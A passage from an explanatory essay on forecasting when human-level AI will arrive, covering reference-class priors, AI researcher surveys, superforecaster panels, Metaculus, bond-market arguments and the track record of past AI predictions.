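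Many jumps had a foreseeable cause. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that airplanes became faster and flew farther for years while ships still held the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once a plane could cover the distance, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Similarly, AI systems might improve steadily at every part of a job but replace nobody until they could do the last part, and then overtake people by a wide margin.

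The size of a technological jump depends on what you measure. The first Atlantic cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have delivered a text of more than 1,400 words sooner. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a reader who regards nuclear weapons as a real break from past trends complains that people choose the metric and the period to fit the story they want to tell.

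AI Impacts counted only leaps forward, so its study gives no base rate for trends that stall, although stalling is the greater threat to a claim about 2100. Some of its examples show how long a stall can last. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The size of British warships rose at an accelerating rate until the 1860s, and extending the trend would have predicted infinitely large ships within a few years. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, sailed in that period and lost money. According to Grace, about 40 years passed before anyone built a bigger one. Engineers could have built larger ships earlier, but few people wanted them.

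### Fusion power and economic growth

A skeptic might compare AGI with fusion power. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers used about a hundred times as much electrical energy as the reaction released. No fusion plant supplies power commercially yet.

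Laplace's rule gives fusion power and AGI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, because researchers have worked on both for about 70 years without success. The comparison is a useful warning that a technology can be possible and well funded but always seem a few decades away. But a list of "long-promised technologies" is biased toward failures, because technologies drop off it once they succeed. People promised flying machines for centuries, but nobody would have listed airplanes after 1903. AI can also help fund its own development before it reaches human level. A system that can do only part of a programmer's work already earns money for building the next one, whereas a fusion reactor that produces 90 percent of the energy it consumes has no surplus power to sell.

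The economist Robin Hanson suggests using past jumps in economic growth as a reference class, which makes human-level AI look more plausible. In his account, the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years since the industrial revolution. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double in weeks or months, and he considers machines that can replace human workers the most likely cause.

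The estimated chance of a new era of faster economic growth by 2100 depends almost entirely on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. Two such changes in two million years imply a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. But the economy doubled about eight times in the hunting era, ten times in the farming era and 15 times since, so there were two changes in 33 doublings. At the current pace, it will double about five more times by 2100, which implies a chance of about 27 percent. Counting in doublings is more sensible because a large, fast-changing economy has more opportunities to invent things than a few bands of hunters. Still, two events are too few to establish a rate. A new era of growth might also come from something other than AI, and human-level AI might arrive without one.

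Another approach starts from the forecaster's own place in history. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that the number of people wondering when AGI will arrive has grown exponentially, so most of them will live shortly before it does. On this argument, anyone wondering now should expect AGI soon. But people could have made the same argument in 1970, and they would have been wrong.

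### When should direct evidence outweigh the prior?

Davidson intended his figures as a starting point, like a rain forecast based only on the average rainfall for the date. They exclude evidence about how close AI is to human ability and how fast it is approaching, which he acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because the best systems were so far from AGI.

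Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change the estimate. Write the prior as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2100 than if it does not:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 17 percent chance is odds of about 0.2. Suppose the isolated observer emerged in 2026 and found that AI could hold a conversation, write most of a company's software and solve research problems in mathematics. If she thought these abilities were five times as likely to exist by then if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't, her odds would rise to about 1, or 50 percent. If she saw the systems as impressive but narrow, like chess programs, she might think the abilities only twice as likely, which would give 29 percent. *Timelines to Transformative AI* reports that superforecasters,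 people with strong records on short-term questions, gave a median of 75 percent for AGI by 2100 in one tournament. Moving from Davidson's 20 percent to 75 percent would require evidence 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't.

The prior deserves less weight here than in many other fields, because the reference classes only loosely resemble AGI and defensible choices among them give probabilities from 2 to 38 percent of AGI by 2100. The direct evidence is detailed and recent, but no one can check its likelihood ratio as Farmer and Lafond checked their formula against thousands of known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of AGI have no such record, since none has yet come true. The prior is therefore still useful as a guard against inferring near certainty from a few years of fast progress.

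A prior restrains a forecast only if the forecaster does not count the same evidence twice. A prior that counts trials in units of compute already accounts for the growth of training runs, so the forecaster should not raise the estimate again because of that growth. The capabilities of the resulting models are new evidence.

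## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how well have such forecasts done?

People use judgment to weigh the direct evidence about AI against a base rate, because no formula can set the weights. Surveys, panels and markets collect these judgments, and the accuracy of past predictions gives some idea of how much to trust them.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers. Her team writes to every author it can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. It covered two of these venues at first and has covered six since 2023. Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The team ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports its main figures. The last two columns give the year by which respondents, taken together,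 saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI and of FAOL.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The forecast date moved by only one year in the six years before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and almost all of the change came after that. (Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, while the journal paper gives 2060.)

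For the 2024 round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate biases the results only if nonrespondents hold different views. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tries to prevent this by paying respondents, sending many reminders and, in 2023, telling invited researchers only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered one question in that round reached the end.

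The known biases probably make the published dates too late. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did, but they were only 84 percent as likely as the average researcher to take part. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from. Grace also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions, which could make the dates too early, but she doubts there were many. She regards the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

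### Asking for a year or for a probability

According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents in 2023 estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability that it would exist within a given number of years. If people had settled beliefs, the two versions of the question would produce the same forecast. Adamczewski (2024) sets out the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

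| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until a 10% chance? | 5 years |
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 years |
| How many years until a 90% chance? | 50 years |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely it was within a given period said 30 percent for 20 years and 50 percent for 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got waits of 17 and 34 years, which correspond to 2040 and 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. The headline date of 2047 combines the results from both wordings, and nobody knows which wording elicits more accurate beliefs.

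The order of the questions may also help explain why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI. Respondents asked about FAOL first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This brings the hardest cases to mind, and respondents to the HLMI question did no similar exercise.

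Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If someone with ten years' experience thinks the area has come a third of the way, the rest will take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the direct answers for HLMI but very far from those for FAOL.

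### From thousands of answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 50. To get a forecast for every year, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's points, then averages the curves' heights in each year.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but often misses the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98 percent. He found that more flexible curves fix this but hardly change the combined result.

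The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2, 20 and 95 percent. The mean is 39 percent and the median is 20. If they put the chance by 2090 at 10, 90 and 100 percent, the mean is 67 percent and the median is 90. The mean is higher than the median for 2050 because one researcher is very confident that HLMI will come soon, and lower for 2090 because another is very confident that it will not. Adamczewski found this pattern throughout the survey. He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, since the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event.

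| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation puts the 50 percent date for FAOL at 2110, compared with 2116 in the published paper.) The choices that move the middle date by decades have less effect on the chance by 2100, which is a little under 80 percent in the first and third rows and a little under 50 percent in the second. With the 2024 answers, the 50 percent date for FAOL also falls just before 2100.

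Researchers disagree more than a single curve can show. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 25 to 100 percent for 2103. For FAOL by 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average near 50 percent describes very few people's views. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is the better way to combine answers, and prefers it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or probabilities.

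### Panels, tournaments and Metaculus

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, so other projects recruit people with a record of accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest of these projects, a panel that answers monthly questions about AI. The project compares the answers of computer scientists, economists and people from industry with those of superforecasters and the general public.

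The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of this panel from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but unlike HLMI, it leaves out physical work such as surgery and house wiring.

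News reports that give the panel's date as simply 2050 leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. An 80 percent chance of arrival this century, with half of that falling by 2050, implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The question is also about what panelists will one day agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. This difference is easy to miss. In an earlier question in the series, panelists guessed what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average guess was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its wording after critics objected.

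In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts. The superforecasters' median forecast was therefore that AGI would probably arrive this century and that humanity would survive it, though people sometimes quote the 0.38 percent figure as if superforecasters dismissed advanced AI.

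Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them, giving more weight to recent ones. To count as the "first general AI system" in its question, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026 it was October 2032, so the date was no longer getting earlier. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs, which may explain part of the gap between Metaculus and the surveys.

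### What interest rates have been taken to show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists have looked for a forecast in the bond market. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term interest rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead by then, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

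A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ measures impatience, including any yearly risk of death, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. In early 2023, inflation-protected 30-year US bonds yielded about 1.5 percent. Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

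The argument works well against near certainty, but much less well against a substantial chance. Suppose that with probability *p*, AI makes the bond's final payment worthless to its owner, because everyone is either extremely rich or dead. The bond is then worth a fraction 1 − *p* of its normal price, and the yearly yield over T years rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

With T = 30, even a 50 percent chance adds only 2.3 percentage points to interest rates, and a 20 percent chance adds 0.7. Central banks, government borrowing and an aging population can easily move rates that much. By 2025 the same bonds yielded about 2.5 percent. If AI explained the entire rise, the formula would imply a chance of 26 percent. But larger government debts and tighter monetary policy are at least as likely to be the cause.

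There is also little reason to expect bond traders to be good at predicting transformative AI. An investor who correctly foresees it in 2045 may wait many years for the price to move, and most funds judge their managers over much shorter periods. 30-year bonds also provide no information about the second half of the century.

### "Within twenty years"

The best-known early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, a forecast now more than 40 years overdue. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would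 be substantially solved within a generation.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala systematically studied a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala saw little sign that expertise helped, as experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. Predictions that were still open also looked much like those that had already failed.

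Their study is the main source for the common claim that AGI is always 15 to 25 years away, though most of the 95 predictions fell outside that window. People who publish a date are also a biased sample, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to publish one. AI Impacts avoids this problem by surveying researchers whether or not they have ever made a prediction. In its surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, 24 and then 18, whereas it would have stayed constant if the predicted date always receded. A skeptic can fairly argue that 18 years is within the 15-to-25-year window, and that researchers may only now have started making the same habitual prediction.

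Such overconfidence weakens forecasts for the 2030s more than it weakens the claim about 2100. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too short by a factor of about four. If the latest survey's 18-year wait were too short by the same factor, HLMI would arrive in about 2094. But this is a single, convenient example, and chess turned out to need far less than general intelligence. Simon's forecast about all human work is already too short by a factor of three, and that factor is still growing.

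Skeptics have also made large errors. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

Since 2022, forecasters with good records have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests that had been decided by then, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability below 10 percent, and experts gave them about 25 percent.

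The 2026 panel survey had a similar problem before it closed. Respondents forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, and all three groups gave medians of three to three and a half hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours that month, although METR did not add the new model to its tracker until May 8. The panel's forecasts of when the horizon would reach eight hours look cautious even without that model. At METR's slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 to eight hours, or 2.4 doublings, by September 2027. All three groups in effect predicted a slowdown, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

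Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours essay on AGI by 2030, published a wider comparison in October 2026. It includes his own forecasts, made as a panel member.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
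| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

On both tests, Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel did. By his estimate, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less.

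Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Panelists later gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. These forecasts can't be called wrong until mathematicians validate OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution, but the hundreds of lesser results that followed make the forecasts look far too cautious.

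The date of 2054 is also odd because respondents to the same survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. Together, the two dates would have machines surpassing people at every task 12 years before they solve a famous problem in mathematics. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians can't solve these problems either, and the team randomly assigned many questions to different people. But the gap suggests that few respondents had a worked-out picture of how AI would develop.

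Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slower, older one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a forecast that assumes the same gain in points each year will be much too low.

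### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them in large numbers. The 2016 AI Impacts survey shared 18 tasks with later surveys, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of them.

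Leaders of AI companies have tended to name dates that are somewhat too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but this was not true of the software industry by then. Todd thinks such statements were still closer to the truth than most forecasts. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Even if AGI takes three times as long as these leaders expect, most of their forecasts would still put it well before 2100.

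The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 also ran ahead of events overall. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario has AI surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the estimated pace, that would happen between about May and December 2027. The scenario's revenue figure, however, was too low. *AI 2027* presented its course of events as the single most likely one, but the group's median dates were somewhat later. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although many readers took it for science fiction.

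Forecasters have so far underestimated what AI can do more than they have underestimated its economic effects. Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd also predicted that the leading AI companies would be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

### What does short-term accuracy say about 2100?

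These results cover about 18 months, and most of the misses have a common cause. Anyone who expected the faster trend since 2024 to fade would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons, so a dozen such misses should count as closer to one error than to a dozen. If the trend fades in 2028, many of the same people will overestimate progress because they again misjudged how long the trend would last.

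The record of superforecasters is also weaker evidence about AI than their reputation suggests. They earned that reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified them, had earlier found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. Good forecasters often start by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are, which works well for elections and border disputes but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

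The organizers of the 2022 tournament found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and how much existential risk they had forecast. The early results therefore don't show which side's long-range forecasts are more reliable.

A forecast of next year's benchmark score also depends mainly on the speed of progress, while a forecast for 2100 depends more on whether something stops progress, or whether the definition of AGI is so strict that people never agree it has been met. The panel's median forecast gives a 20 percent chance that most panelists will never agree this century that AGI exists. Learning that AI reached a score on FrontierMath three years early should lower that figure only slightly, unless it also makes a barrier to further progress look less likely. Success at unsolved mathematics may make one look somewhat less likely, because a barrier to original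 reasoning was among the more plausible ones.

No AGI forecast has come true yet, so nobody can check whether forecasters who give 80 percent odds on such questions are right 80 percent of the time. The only predictions old enough to judge are the failed ones from the 1960s, which came from a few people who knew very little about what building AGI would require.

### How much does agreement count?

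Most of these sources put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 between about half and four-fifths. That agreement would be impressive if thousands of people had reached it separately. To see how much shared information weakens it, suppose that every forecaster's error has the same typical size and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of

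n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,580 respondents of 2024 are worth about ten independent forecasters, and with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. A larger survey would hardly help.

The forecasts are probably highly correlated. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the obvious cause is that forecasters had all seen the same new chatbots. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. But forecasters on Metaculus read the compute models, the modelers read the surveys, and both follow the same few charts from Epoch AI and METR.

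In a 2023 review of forecasts, which Grace and colleagues summarize, the median dates from formal models ranged from 2052 to after 3000. The median dates from people's overall judgment were closer together, between about 2039 and 2060, excluding the survey question on full automation of labor (FAOL). These forecasters may have agreed because they weighed the evidence sensibly and ignored the worst models, but they may also have influenced one another.

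Selection adds a further bias, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, where the survey originated, with American adults. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

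Some of this gap may exist because Anthropic's employees are better informed. They use AI more intensively than most people, and 59 percent of them said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work. They also see models before the public does. But a survey can't show how much of the gap comes from this information and how much from the views that led them to take the job.

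Researchers differ in similar ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics and people at the leading companies both expected AI agents to become better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research itself. They disagreed only about what would follow, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth. The mainly academic respondents to the AAAI survey were similarly skeptical that scaling present methods would be enough.

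Incentives could push forecasts in either direction. A company raising billions of dollars benefits if investors believe AGI is near, and people who work to prevent an AI disaster have reason to stress that time is short. A professor risks ridicule by naming an early date that passes, but loses little by being too cautious, because few people remember who failed to predict something. Company leaders' recent forecasts came closer than those of most disinterested forecasters, so the recent record does not support simply discounting forecasts from people with money at stake.

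Forecasters often disagree even when they share information. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The FAOL answers also suggest disagreement, with clusters near zero and near certainty. If forecasters were only repeating one another, their opinions would be more uniform. But they are most likely to share errors about things none of them can observe yet, such as whether a barrier lies somewhere beyond the abilities of present systems, and adding more forecasters cannot correct those errors.
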